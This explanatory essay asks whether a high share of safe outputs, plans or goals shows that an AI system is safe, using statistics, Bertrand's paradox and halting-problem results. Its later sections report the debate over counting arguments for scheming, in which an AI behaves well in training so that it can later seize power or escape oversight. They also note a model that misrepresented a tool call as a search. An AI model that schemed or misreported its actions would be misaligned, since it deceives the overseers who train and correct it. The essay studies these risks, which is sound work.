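# Whether a High Proportion of Safe Behaviours Shows That a System Is Safe

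## What it means to say that most behaviours are safe

Claims about the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) often take the form of a proportion. A developer tests a chatbot on thousands of requests, finds that it handles nearly all of them harmlessly, and publishes the percentage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, gives a robustness score of 99.99% on tests in which users try to override instructions that take priority over their own. Other proportions come from reasoning rather than tests. Someone might argue that a large share of the plans a machine could follow, or of the goals it could have, would be harmless, or that a large share would be disastrous. People infer from both kinds of proportion that a system is safe or dangerous. The inference is sometimes sound, but it always needs premises beyond the proportion, and these are easy to miss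 because "most of its behaviours are safe" sounds so much like "it is safe".

### The parts of the claim

In this report, a system takes an input and produces an output. For a language model, a program that generates text, the input is a request and any earlier conversation, and the output is the reply. For an agent, a model that acts through software tools, the output is a whole run of actions. A *safety property* is a stated condition that an output either meets or violates, such as "contains no working instructions for making a nerve agent". Someone has to judge whether each output meets the condition, and developers often use a second AI model as the judge.

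A definition of safe behaviour has to include the system's environment, at least implicitly. A command that deletes a database does no damage in a test environment but may ruin a company on a live server. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), drawing on their experience with aircraft and other critical systems, argue in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that safety makes sense only for a system together with its environment, because the hazards are all in the environment. They say this is why the US aviation regulator certifies airplanes, engines and propellers but not software separately.

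A claim about "most" outputs also requires a rule for how much each possibility counts. This rule is the *weighting* (in mathematics, a measure or probability distribution). A weighting might count every possible input once, or count each input as often as users send it, and the same system can look very safe under one and very unsafe under the other. The *unsafe fraction* is the share of possibilities, under a stated weighting, that violate the safety property, and the safe fraction is the rest. When the weighting is the *deployment distribution*, the distribution of inputs the system receives in use, the unsafe fraction is called the *failure probability*, which is the chance that one use goes wrong.

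Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, put this compactly. They take a model M, a distribution D over its inputs, and a property C that equals 1 when the output shows the unwanted behaviour and 0 when it does not. The unsafe fraction is then

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], where x comes from D.

Changing D, or moving the line that C marks, changes the number even though the model stays the same. The M in their experiments is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output. Chatbots usually pick each piece of text partly at random, so they may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore use the *elicitation probability* of a query, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour when the model's answer is sampled. The failure probability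 of such a model is the average of these chances over the queries that users send.

### Inputs, outputs and designs

The possibilities in "most possibilities are safe" can be inputs to one finished system, outputs or plans the system could produce, or designs and goals it could have had instead of its own. Users choose the inputs, the model's sampling or planning determines the output, and a training process determines the design. A proportion that holds for one kind of possibility may not hold for another, even for the same model.

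In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five openly available models that had gone through safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, took the most likely continuation at every step, 1.6% of the requests drew a harmful reply. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74.0% of the requests drew at least one harmful reply. So the model handles more than 98% of these requests safely with the first method, yet roughly three quarters of them can lead to a harmful reply. A request counts towards the 74% even if only one of its 10,000 replies is harmful, so the figure does not show that harmful replies are common.

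Counting all possible outputs, regardless of how likely a system is to produce them, gives larger but less informative numbers. The small models in Wu and Hilton's experiments have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens (words or pieces of words), which allows about 10^468 different texts of a hundred tokens. Nearly all of these texts are harmless gibberish. But the safe fraction is the same for every program that can print those tokens, including one written to print only malicious code.

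A *counting argument* goes from how many possibilities have a feature to how likely the actual case is to have it. The term is most often used when the possibilities are designs or goals. A passage in the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* bears on all such arguments. Even if someone could calculate the chance that a randomly chosen neural network behaves catastrophically, the Center expects that figure to be a terrible estimate for a trained network, because training does not pick a network at random.

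### The argument in premises

Written out in full, the inference from a proportion to safety runs as follows.

1. Most possibilities are safe under weighting W.
2. The system's actual behaviour follows W: each possibility turns up as often as its weight implies.
3. The number of uses, times the unsafe fraction, times the harm of the worst failure, comes to something tolerable.

Therefore the system is safe.

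People usually leave out the premise that a system's actual behaviour is like a random draw from the behaviours being counted. Without it, the proportion of safe behaviours describes what is possible, but not how likely the system is to behave safely. Nearly every sequence of digits fails to open a given bank vault, but a person who knows the combination can still open it. Sometimes the premise is close to true by construction, as when a developer tests a model on a random sample of last week's real requests and next week's requests are much the same. Often it is false. In the Astra system card, OpenAI warns that error rates on its deliberately difficult benchmarks do not represent average traffic, so treating those rates as failure probabilities would make the model look worse than it is.

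Alignment Research Center observes that catastrophic actions are so complex that an AI system will not take one by chance, and that the danger comes from a system that sometimes chooses one deliberately. If that is right, catastrophic plans will be a vanishingly small share of all possible plans for benign and malign systems alike, so their rarity cannot help to tell the two apart.

The premise about tolerable harm determines what "safe" means in the conclusion. In engineering, a safety case is a document that argues that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, which does not require the system to be harmless. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), a proposal from the University of York, lists sensitivity to context and proportionality to risk among the long-established norms for safety cases. How much risk is acceptable is what Bloomfield and Rushby call a social and political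 matter, not a technical one. They note that people have judged deaths from autonomous vehicles to be a hundred times less tolerable than deaths in accidents that human drivers cause.

### One failure in a million

Suppose that a system has a failure probability of one in a million and answers a million queries a day. Its safe fraction is 99.9999%. Write ε for the failure probability and n for the number of uses. The expected number of failures is nε, here one a day. The chance of at least one failure is a different quantity. A single use goes well with probability 1 − ε, and if the uses are independent, all n go well with probability (1 − ε)^n, so the chance of at least one failure is

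1 − (1 − ε)^n.

For this system, the chance of at least one failure in a day is about 63%. The other 37% of days have none, but the average is still one failure a day because about a quarter of all days have two or more. Angell and colleagues use the same figures in a footnote and treat the average number of failures and the chance of at least one as equal, an approximation that works only when nε is far below one. Over a week, the chance of at least one failure exceeds 99.9%, and in this sense heavy use turns low-probability events into "eventual certainties" (*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, 2026). At a billion queries a day, the system would fail about a thousand times daily.

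The formula assumes that every use is independent and has the same chance of failure. Where queries differ in risk, Jones and colleagues give each its own elicitation probability, multiply the chances of success, and subtract the product from one to get the chance of at least one failure. Dependence between uses makes a greater difference. In the extreme case, a day's million answers either all fail together or all succeed. The expected number of failures is still one a day, but the chance of a day with any failures falls to one in a million, and on such a day all million answers fail.

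Whether a failure a day is acceptable depends on what the failure is. Few developers would delay a release over one rude reply a day, and real rates of mild misbehaviour are higher than that. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 used a browser tool as a calculator, while presenting the action as a search, in about 35 of every 100,000 turns of real conversation. That is a safe fraction of 99.965%, or about 350 lapses in every million turns. Bloomfield and Rushby caution that minor risks may become intolerable on a vast scale, but small harms add up gradually, and a developer who sees the complaints has time to make repairs.

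Some failures cannot be repaired. Alignment Research Center reserves "catastrophic" for behaviour that must never occur in the real world, such as destroying all life on Earth. A self-driving car hitting a pedestrian does not qualify. The relevant measure for catastrophic harm is the chance of even one failure over the system's whole working life, not the daily average. At a million queries a day for ten years, keeping that chance below 1% requires a failure probability below about three in a trillion per query, some 360,000 times lower than the rate that was acceptable for rudeness. In a programming tutorial, Wheeler describes a program with a one-in-a-million chance per hour of doing something that kills a million people. It has a better than 99% chance of getting through its first year without doing so. Wheeler expects that most people would call it unsafe, and the expected toll of one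 death an hour supports that judgement.

Some scoring methods combine frequency and severity into a single number. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) score an agent's safety as one minus the product of the chance that it violates a constraint and the average severity of its violations, which they grade 0.25, 0.5 or 1. They keep this score out of their overall reliability average because averaging would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. This precaution is right but does not go far enough. Because severity is capped at 1, even the worst violation counts only as much as four low-severity ones. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of its tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of them.

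### Existence, frequency and observation

It is easy to slide between saying that no unsafe output exists, that unsafe outputs are rare, and that nobody has seen one.

The claim that a system has no unsafe outputs covers every input, so a single counterexample refutes it, however the inputs are weighted. Testing alone could establish it only by checking every case. Wheeler points out that even a trivial program with ten 16-bit integers has 2^160 possible states. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 5 × 10^31 years.

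Calling unsafe behaviours rare means that they make up a small fraction of all behaviours under some weighting, but it leaves open whether any exist. In an example from the Alignment Research Center, half the functions in a collection never output 1, the other half output 1 on exactly one of their N possible inputs, and no practical computation is assumed to be able to tell which kind a given function is. If an output of 1 stands for disaster and we pick a function at random, the unsafe fraction is at most 1/N when every input counts equally. That fraction is tiny when N is large, yet the chance that a disastrous input exists is still one half.

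A report that nobody has seen an unsafe output covers only the outputs that were sampled, and it depends on whether whoever checked them would have noticed one. Wu and Hilton note that when the failure probability is well below one in n, a sample of n inputs almost always contains no failures, so it cannot distinguish a probability of 10^-10 from one of 10^-20. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a test in which the company replays past conversations with a new model before release, and acknowledges that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a run of a million. The chance that it appears is about 10%. A service that handled a billion conversations would have about a hundred such failures on average. Failures that do appear in a sample can also be missed. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that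 the AI judges in studies like theirs make mistakes, and that a capable enough misaligned system could do harm that a judge fails to notice.

A careful report of a clean test, one that found no failures, therefore gives an upper limit on the failure rate. Before examining the traffic, Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in it at a rate of about 0.003% or more. Even if that hypothesis is true, a behaviour just under that rate could still occur nearly thirty times in every million turns. In any such case, Bloomfield and Rushby ask for separate judgments of how safe the system is and how confident anyone can be in that assessment. The number of clean tests needed to support a given failure probability is a statistical question.

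By comparison, a mathematical proof that one design is safe rules out unsafe outputs for every input its assumptions cover, however those inputs are weighted and however many times the system is used. It does not cover inputs outside those assumptions, or harms that its definition of safety leaves out.

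## How the choice of weighting fixes the proportion

"Most cards in this pack are not aces" has a clear meaning because everyone would count each card once. But when there are infinitely many possibilities, or several reasonable ways to list them, the proportion with a given feature depends on the weighting. Two people can then agree on which possibilities have the feature and still disagree about whether most of them do.

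### Bertrand's chord problem

In the nineteenth century, the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand imagined an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners touching the circle. He asked how likely it is that a randomly chosen chord, which is a straight line between two points on the circle, is longer than a side of the triangle. Shackel (2024) goes through Bertrand's three answers in *Brentano's Solution to Bertrand's Paradox*.

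1. Fix one end of the chord and measure the angle between the chord and the tangent at that point. The angle lies between 0 and 90 degrees, and the chord is longer than the side when the angle exceeds 60. If all angles are equally likely, the chance is 30/90, or 1/3.
2. Fix the chord's direction and draw the radius that meets it at right angles. The chord is longer than the side when it crosses the inner half of that radius. If all crossing points are equally likely, the chance is 1/2.
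3. Look at the chord's midpoint. The chord is longer than the side when the midpoint lies within a smaller circle that has the same centre and half the radius. The smaller circle has a quarter of the area, so if all midpoints are equally likely, the chance is 1/4.

The arithmetic is right each time, but the weightings differ. Half of all chords have their midpoints more than half a radius from the centre if equal distances from the centre count equally, and three quarters do if equal areas count equally.

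All three answers rely on the *principle of indifference*, the rule that alternatives are equally probable when we know of no reason to expect one rather than another. Bertrand's problem is the main objection to the principle, because an event has only one probability and here the principle yields three. Shackel calls this a true paradox because rejecting the principle seems absurd too. Without the principle, someone who knows only that a pack is well shuffled could be right to give the King of Hearts and the Ace of Spades different chances.

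Defenders of the principle have two replies. Marinoff, in *A Resolution of Bertrand's Paradox* (1994), argues that Bertrand's question is vague and that the trouble goes away once someone states clearly how to pick the chord. The physicist Edwin Jaynes, in *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973), argues that the question has a single answer. Since Bertrand did not specify the circle's size or position, the answer should stay the same when the circle shrinks or moves. Only the weighting by distance passes this test, so the answer is 1/2. Jaynes adds that experiments are most likely to produce this distribution, because producing it takes the least skill. Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* (2007), offers a general refutation of Marinoff's strategy and sees no reason to think that Jaynes's can succeed.

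For safety claims, it matters more that Marinoff and Jaynes both get a number by adding something to the bare set of chords. Marinoff adds a procedure for choosing a chord, and Jaynes adds symmetries. With dice, the addition is physical. Norton points out in *Problems for Probability* that the faces are equally likely because people make dice as perfect cubes and roll them vigorously. Requests to a chatbot have no symmetry like the circle's. Moving the circle leaves the chord problem unchanged, but changing one word of a request can turn a harmless reply into a harmful one. Arguments that an AI system will probably have dangerous goals because most possible goals are dangerous also need something added to the bare set of goals.

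### A theorem about almost all programs

Chords form a continuum, but a theorem about the halting problem shows that the same difficulty arises with things that people can count one by one, such as computer programs. The halting problem is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this correctly for every program. In *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, first published in 2006, Hamkins and Miasnikov proved that a very simple algorithm can do it for almost every program.

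The programs run on a Turing machine, a simplified model of a computer. A head moves one cell at a time along a tape that has a left end but goes on forever to the right. Each cell holds a 0 or a 1. The head starts on the leftmost cell, with 0s everywhere. The machine has n states, and the program is a table with one instruction for each combination of state and symbol, 2n in all. Each instruction gives a symbol to write, a direction to move, and the next state, which may be one of the n states or a special halt state. With two symbols, two directions and n + 1 possible next states, an instruction can take 4(n + 1) forms. There are therefore (4(n + 1))^(2n) programs with n states, or about 7 × 10^32 programs with ten states.

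Hamkins and Miasnikov count each n-state program once and ask what happens to a proportion as n grows. The *asymptotic density* of a set B of programs is

μ(B) = lim (number of n-state programs in B) / (number of all n-state programs), as n → ∞.

A set of density one need not contain every program. The share outside it only has to shrink towards zero.

A program can never halt if none of its instructions leads to the halt state, and anyone can check this from its table without running it. A single instruction avoids the halt state in n of n + 1 cases, so the share of programs in which all 2n instructions avoid it is (n/(n + 1))^(2n). This share approaches 1/e², about 13.5%, as n grows.

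The main proof depends on what programs do in their first few steps. When a program has very many states, its next state is almost always one it has not yet visited. Among programs with a million states, only about 0.05% return to an earlier state or halt within the first hundred steps.

When a program enters a state for the first time, its behaviour so far doesn't restrict the instruction it follows there. Among the programs that have behaved identically up to that point, exactly half will now move left and half right. Across the whole set of programs, the head therefore moves in a random walk, as if a coin toss decided each step. A result by George Pólya implies that a random walk starting at the left end of the tape will eventually step off it with probability one. Half of all such walks do so on the first move. About 8% are still on the tape after a hundred moves, and about 0.8% after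 ten thousand.

To complete the proof, Hamkins and Miasnikov choose a number of steps k so large that nearly all random walks leave the tape within k steps. They then choose n large enough that nearly all n-state programs go k steps without repeating a state, so nearly all programs of that size run off the end of the tape. The computation then breaks off without reaching the halt state, which counts as not halting. The algorithm runs a program until it halts, runs off the tape or repeats a state. It gives the correct answer in the first two cases and no answer in the third. The share of programs for which it gives no answer tends to zero as n grows.

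The proportion is close to one because of programs that nobody would run. Half of them break down on their first move. Almost any useful program contains loops, so it returns to earlier states, and the algorithm gives up on it if this happens before it halts or breaks down. The theorem is correct, but it does little to help a programmer find out whether real software will stop.

The share of programs that halt also depends on a convention that does not affect how any program behaves. Hamkins and Miasnikov do not count running off the tape as halting, which makes the density of halting programs zero. They note that the density would be one if they did count it.

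### Other machines, other encodings

Many textbooks use a tape that is infinite in both directions. The proof fails for such a tape because there is no end to run off. Hamkins and Miasnikov call this dependence on the model unsatisfactory. Their warm-up result still holds, so an algorithm can decide at least 13.5% of cases on either kind of tape. In *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015) still considered it an open question whether an algorithm could decide almost all cases on a two-way tape.

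The theorem fails, even on a one-way tape, if the states are numbered differently. In *On the Generic Undecidability of the Halting Problem for Normalized Turing Machines*, Rybalov (2017) considers programs whose early instructions may not refer to states with high numbers. Every Turing machine has an equivalent of this form, so the restriction does not reduce what the machines can compute. Rybalov proves that no algorithm decides halting for almost all of these programs, on either kind of tape. The original proof relies on early steps nearly always leading to new states, and under the restriction they no longer do.

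Valmari (2013), in *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem*, calls what happens in such theorems "an anomaly stealing the result". One of Valmari's examples is an invented language that works like the programming language C++, except that a program halts at once unless the first half of its text consists of spaces. Every C++ program has an equivalent in this language, but almost all programs in it halt for this trivial reason. Ordinary C++ also has an anomaly. Valmari proves that the share of character strings that are valid C++ programs tends to zero as the strings get longer. Anyone who counts all strings, and treats those that fail to compile as programs that do not halt, can therefore "decide" almost every case by trying to compile it.

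Valmari then removes these anomalies by counting only valid C++ programs without comments, each paired with an input file. Under this weighting, every tester that never gives a wrong answer must reply "I don't know" to a share of cases that stays above some positive constant as the size grows. This rules out a theorem like Hamkins and Miasnikov's for this weighting, but it does not show that hard cases are common. The constant from the proof is 256^−(s+1), where s is the length in bytes of a program that contains the tester. For a 1,000-byte program, that is about 10^−2411.

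Bienvenu and colleagues get a similar result for all programming languages in which the shortest program for any output is at most a fixed number of bits longer than in any other language. If all strings up to a given length count equally, every algorithm for deciding whether programs halt gives a wrong answer or no answer for a positive share of those strings at all sufficiently large lengths. In these languages, the share of programs that halt also keeps fluctuating as the length grows, without approaching a limit.

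### How fast the exceptions disappear

A density of one describes the limit as the number of states grows, but real programs have a finite size. On the one-way tape, the share of exceptions shrinks slowly. A rough calculation suggests that it falls in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of states, so halving it takes sixteen times as many states.

A stricter standard requires the share of exceptions to shrink exponentially. In 2007 Rybalov proved that no algorithm can decide halting to that standard. The proof, as Valmari explains it, relies on adding states that a program never reaches, which makes larger copies that behave identically. For a program with m states, these copies make up at least 1/(4(n + 1))^(2m) of all n-state programs. For a given m, that share falls only as a power of n, so exceptions that shrank exponentially would eventually be rarer than the copies.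 An algorithm could then try larger and larger copies of any program until it got an answer for one of them. That would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

Fast convergence does not make a proportion meaningful, however. *Report on Generic Case Complexity* (Gilman, Miasnikov and colleagues, 2007) discusses the Post correspondence problem, another task that no algorithm can solve in every case. Given a list of pairs of words, the task is to decide whether there is a sequence of pairs, with repeats allowed, in which the first words joined together spell the same text as the second words joined together. In any solution, one word of the opening pair must begin with the other, so an algorithm can answer "no" whenever the list contains no such pair. With a two-letter alphabet and twenty pairs of words of up to twenty letters, this settles more than 99.9% of all possible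 inputs, and the share of exceptions shrinks exponentially as inputs grow. The algorithm succeeds this often only because, in a random pair, one word hardly ever begins with the other.

### Proportions that survive reordering

If an encoding can create a proportion, one remedy is to accept only proportions that hold under every encoding. *Asymptotic density, immunity, and randomness* (Astor, 2014) develops this idea for sets of whole numbers, which can stand for programs or inputs. In the usual order, half of all numbers are even. If the odd numbers are moved to positions 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and even numbers fill the other positions, every number still appears exactly once, but 99% of the first 10,000 are even, and the density of the even numbers rises to one. Astor shows that for any algorithm that gives answers on infinitely many inputs, a computer can reorder the inputs so that the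 algorithm gives answers on almost all of them.

Astor therefore proposes *intrinsic density*, which a set has only if its density is the same under every reordering a computer can carry out. Similarly, a problem counts as decidable for almost all inputs when it remains so under every such reordering. The halting problem is not decidable in this sense. Astor proves this by extending Rice's theorem, a classic result about which questions about programs are undecidable.

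Requiring the proportion to be the same in every order is too strict to be useful for safety claims. Suppose that a computer can check whether any given request to a system leads to a safe output, and that there are infinitely many safe requests and infinitely many unsafe ones. By Astor's results, some reorderings give the safe requests a density of one and others give them a density of zero. So if developers can check a safety property of this kind automatically, the proportion of safe requests depends on the order. A real model accepts inputs only up to some maximum length, so the set of inputs is finite and reordering it doesn't change the proportion. But counting every input once is still a choice of weighting that needs to be justified.

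### Three weightings for a language model

Gilman and colleagues also define density using any probability distribution over the inputs, instead of counting every input equally. A language model developer can choose from at least three distributions.

The uniform weighting counts every possible text once, so nearly everything it counts is gibberish. Under this weighting, the proportion of possible outputs that are safe is the same for every model. The proportion of inputs that a model handles safely can differ between models, but only because they respond differently to gibberish.

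Weighting replies by the model's own output probabilities is more informative. For any request, the model computes a probability for each possible next token. These probabilities determine how likely each reply is, and therefore the request's elicitation probability. If users get replies sampled in the same way, this weighting describes what the model will do once it receives the request, but not how often anyone will send it.

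The deployment distribution supplies the missing part. Write D(x) for the share of uses in which the request is x, and p(x) for the elicitation probability of x. The failure probability is then

Σ D(x) · p(x), summed over all requests x.

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer half the time to one particular request of a hundred tokens, and never to any other. With the vocabulary of Wu and Hilton's small models, there are about 10^468 texts of that length. If each text has equal weight as a request, the chance of a harmful answer is about 5 × 10^−469. Once someone has sent the harmful request, the chance under the model's own probabilities is one half. If one use in a million consists of that request, the failure probability is 5 × 10^−7. A service with a million uses a day would then give a harmful answer every two days on average. If someone posts the request on a popular forum and its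 share of uses rises to one in a thousand, the same model gives about 500 harmful answers a day.

Predicting how often a system will fail in use requires the deployment distribution, because neither of the other weightings can give an expected number of failures without it. Using this distribution also makes one premise of the argument from proportion to safety true by definition, since possibilities turn up in use exactly as often as it implies. But the prediction needs the distribution for the period it covers, which developers can only estimate, usually from past traffic. They should therefore state which users and which period the traffic came from, and they need a new estimate when either changes.

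## Counting possible goals, plans and trained systems

For a chatbot already in use, developers can estimate from past traffic how much each request should count, but no such records exist for AI systems that nobody has built. To judge whether those systems will be dangerous, people have often counted possibilities instead, such as the goals a system could have, the plans it could follow, or the internal settings its training could end with. Most of these arguments conclude that AI will probably be dangerous because most of the possibilities are. They assume, as the argument from proportion to safety does, that the actual system is like a random draw from the possibilities being counted.

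### The counting argument for scheming

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith 2023) examines whether an AI system might behave well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Such a system, called a *schemer*, would have to understand that it is in training and have a goal that extends beyond the current *episode*, the stretch of activity for which training rewards it. It would also have to conclude that earning a high reward now will help it, or other AI systems, gain the power to pursue that goal. In the usual account, training alters systems that perform badly, so a system can protect its goal by performing well.

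Many different goals, such as filling the world with paperclips or with staples, would give a system a reason to scheme. A system that is not scheming earns a high reward only if its goal fits what the training rewards, and few goals do. Carlsmith bases two versions of a counting argument on this difference. In the strict version, most of the possible high-reward systems are schemers, so other things being equal we should expect training to produce one. In the hazy version, which Carlsmith finds more convincing, there seem to be many ways for a system to become a schemer and still earn a high reward, so we should give substantial weight to the possibility of scheming unless someone can explain why training would avoid it.

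Carlsmith admits that the hazy version of the counting argument is "not especially principled", but thinks that some form of counting underlies most other arguments for expecting scheming. Carlsmith estimates about a 25% chance of scheming if developers use standard methods to train goal-directed systems sophisticated enough to scheme.

The large number of suitable goals also creates a problem for the argument, one that Carlsmith credits to the researcher Katja Grace. If paperclips and staples lead to equally good behaviour in training, the reward doesn't favour either goal, and further training could turn a paperclip schemer into a staple schemer. Behaving well would then not help the system get more paperclips. Carlsmith guesses that a system that foresaw this would not bother to scheme, unless the various possible schemers found some way to cooperate.

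### A parallel argument about overfitting

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) gives an argument of the same form that leads to a false conclusion. A neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI, contains many adjustable numbers, called *parameters*. Training changes them little by little until the network does well on a set of examples. A network *overfits* when it gets those examples right but fails on new ones. A network has to compute a fairly specific function to do well on new examples, whereas a network that overfits can give almost any answer to them. There are therefore more ways to overfit than to do well on new examples. By this reasoning, training should produce networks that overfit.

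Belrose and Pope work this out for a network that learned to add two numbers between 0 and 9,999 from 992 examples. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so about 10^430,096,561 functions agree with all the examples. If each function counts equally, only about one in 10^185,000,000 of them gets more than half of the other problems right. Yet networks do learn to solve addition problems outside their examples.

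This is true even though networks can overfit. Belrose and Pope cite experiments in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained networks to do well on the training examples and badly on others. On a test where guessing would score 50%, these networks scored below 53%, while ordinary training produced one that scored 98.5%. The bad networks often had parameter values similar to those of the good one.

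Belrose and Pope conclude that both arguments fail because each relies on the principle of indifference, which gives three different answers to Bertrand's chord problem. They put the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

Carlsmith replied with a story about Bob, who ate out in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about Bob's tastes, it seems reasonable to give substantial weight to his having chosen a Chinese restaurant. We then learn that he also played golf, in a city with 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room. Counting would have misled us about his leisure activity, but Carlsmith doubts that this should change our minds much about the restaurant. In the same way, the absence of overfitting is evidence against scheming only if whatever prevents overfitting also works against scheming.

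The story supports the hazy version better than the strict one. The chance of Chinese food is 91% if each restaurant counts equally, and one third if each cuisine does. Both chances are substantial, but nothing in the story shows which to use.

Much therefore depends on what prevents overfitting. A common answer is that training favours simple functions. That could make schemers more likely, because a schemer can have a very simple goal, while other systems need a goal complicated enough to match what the training rewards. Belrose and Pope object that one could argue for overfitting in the same way, since a network that gives the same answer to every new question is also simple. Carlsmith answers that such a network would have to follow one rule for the training examples and another for everything else, which does not seem simple.

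Other arguments suggest that training is less likely to produce a schemer. A schemer has to spend some of its computation thinking about the training process, deciding to scheme and watching for a chance to act. Carlsmith suggests that systems that don't do this may earn more reward. Belrose and Pope add that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, while a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly when it detects a subtle sign that it could escape. These arguments concern what training favours, and Carlsmith agrees that good evidence about this could quickly outweigh a counting argument.

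Steven Byrnes, commenting on the essay, distinguishes schemers from networks that overfit. More varied training can expose a network that has learned the wrong rule. Another commenter gives the example of a video-game agent that learned to run to the right because the coin it was supposed to collect was always at the right-hand end. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes was enough to correct this. But a capable schemer would pass such tests too, because giving the right answers during training is the best way to pursue almost any long-range goal. Byrnes adds that the video-game agent was nowhere near capable of deliberate scheming, and that counting arguments provide negligible evidence of danger if other reasons already rule out such scheming.

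Belrose and Pope also question whether goals can be counted. They regard a goal as a way of describing patterns in a system's behaviour, not as a separate part of the system that could hold any content. They illustrate this with the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about frogs. A frog that snaps at flies and a frog that snaps at small black dots will catch the same flies wherever most small black dots are flies. If no fact about the frog determines which goal it has, listing two goals does not identify two kinds of frog. Carlsmith replies that explicit goals do explain some behaviour, as when someone buys a ticket to New York because they want to be there. If AI systems plan in that way, their goals are more than a convenient description, though Carlsmith agrees that scheming becomes a much stranger hypothesis if they do not.

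### Counting parameter settings instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, who defends counting arguments, agrees that counting functions is a mistake and proposes counting parameter settings instead. Many settings can compute the same function, and a simple function usually has more of them because it leaves more parameters free to take any value. Simple functions that generalise could therefore outweigh the far more numerous functions that overfit. Counting settings is also closer to what happens in practice, since training starts from randomly chosen parameters.

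In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested how closely training small networks resembles sampling parameters at random and keeping only the settings that fit the training examples. For each task, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks from different random starting points, usually stopping each one as soon as it classified every training example correctly. They counted how often each pattern of answers appeared on a set of test inputs, then compared these frequencies with the results of random sampling. The experiments are evidence that training approximates this kind of sampling.

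For larger networks, Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate the volume of the region of parameter space around a trained network in which its behaviour stays almost the same. They start from the network's parameters and move in a random direction until its outputs differ from the original outputs by more than a set amount. They repeat this in many random directions and record the distance moved, r, each time. If the network has n parameters, the volume is proportional to the average of r^n.

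Because n can be in the millions, a few unusually long distances dominate this average, and random directions almost always miss them. The simplest version of the method therefore tends to underestimate the volume by millions of orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose get larger and more accurate estimates by sampling more often from directions in which behaviour changes slowly, then correcting for the uneven sampling, but they still do not know how close these estimates are to the true volume.

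For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate that parameters drawn at random would land in the right region about once in 10^360,000,000 attempts. They compare this with correctly guessing one particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row.

Scherlis and Belrose also compared two image classifiers. They trained one normally and the other to do well on its training images but badly on a set of extra images. By the end of training, the classifier that generalised badly occupied a smaller region of parameter space. This fits the *volume hypothesis*, which holds that training tends to find networks that take up more of that space. Scherlis and Belrose say that any specific version of the hypothesis needs more research, and they doubt the strongest version, that training amounts to exact random sampling.

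The experiment compared only one region of each kind. The total amount of parameter space that overfits also depends on the number of such regions, which the experiment did not measure. The experiment also did not include schemers, so it does not show whether they occupy more or less parameter space than other systems that perform equally well in training. Alexander Turner, an AI researcher who has proved counting theorems about power-seeking, thinks a sound counting argument for scheming would need something close to this comparison between schemers and other systems. According to Turner, Hubinger agrees that nobody understands parameter space well enough to make it.

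### Plans for very hard tasks

Other counting arguments concern the plans a system could follow. In 2023 the AI safety writer Rob Bensinger imagined drawing a plan at random from all the plans that could be written down, with shorter plans more likely to be drawn. He argued that if all we knew about the plan was that it would achieve some extremely ambitious technological goal, such as running a simulation of a human brain at high speed, then carrying it out would almost certainly kill everyone. A plan is more likely to succeed if it also gathers resources and removes possible obstacles, and people can be both resources and obstacles. On this view, the plans themselves are dangerous even if the machine has no ill will.

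Bensinger expects current methods to produce AI systems whose plans resemble random successful plans more than those of very able humans. Human plans seem safe partly because they come from brains with similar values and ways of thinking, which an AI system need not share. Pope disputes this, arguing that networks trained on human-produced material acquire human-like tendencies, at least to some extent.

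Turner answers that any claim about most successful plans assumes a way of selecting plans. The environment determines which plans would work and how much success a planner gives up by restricting itself to safe ones, but not whether the planner will accept that loss. If no safe plan could achieve the task, the danger would lie in the task. Otherwise, the outcome also depends on which plans the system considers and which it rejects.

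A simple calculation shows how much the selection matters. The odds that a system will choose a lethal plan over a safe one are

The odds that a system chooses a lethal plan rather than a safe one are (number of lethal plans ÷ number of safe plans) × (average chance of choosing a given lethal plan ÷ average chance of choosing a given safe plan).

Suppose 99 of every 100 plans that would succeed are lethal, and the other is safe. If the system is equally likely to choose any of them, it will choose a lethal plan 99% of the time. If it is 10,000 times as likely to choose a given safe plan as a given lethal one, it will choose a lethal plan about 1% of the time.

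Giving shorter plans more weight is one assumption about the second ratio. The result also depends on the language used to write the plans, as it does for the share of programs that halt. Bensinger limits this problem by considering only existing formal languages, but nobody has shown that AI systems choose plans in anything like this way. Turner allows for a weaker prediction, that training a system hard for success will tend to make it choose dangerous plans. Experiments could provide evidence for or against it.

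### A theorem about avoiding shutdown

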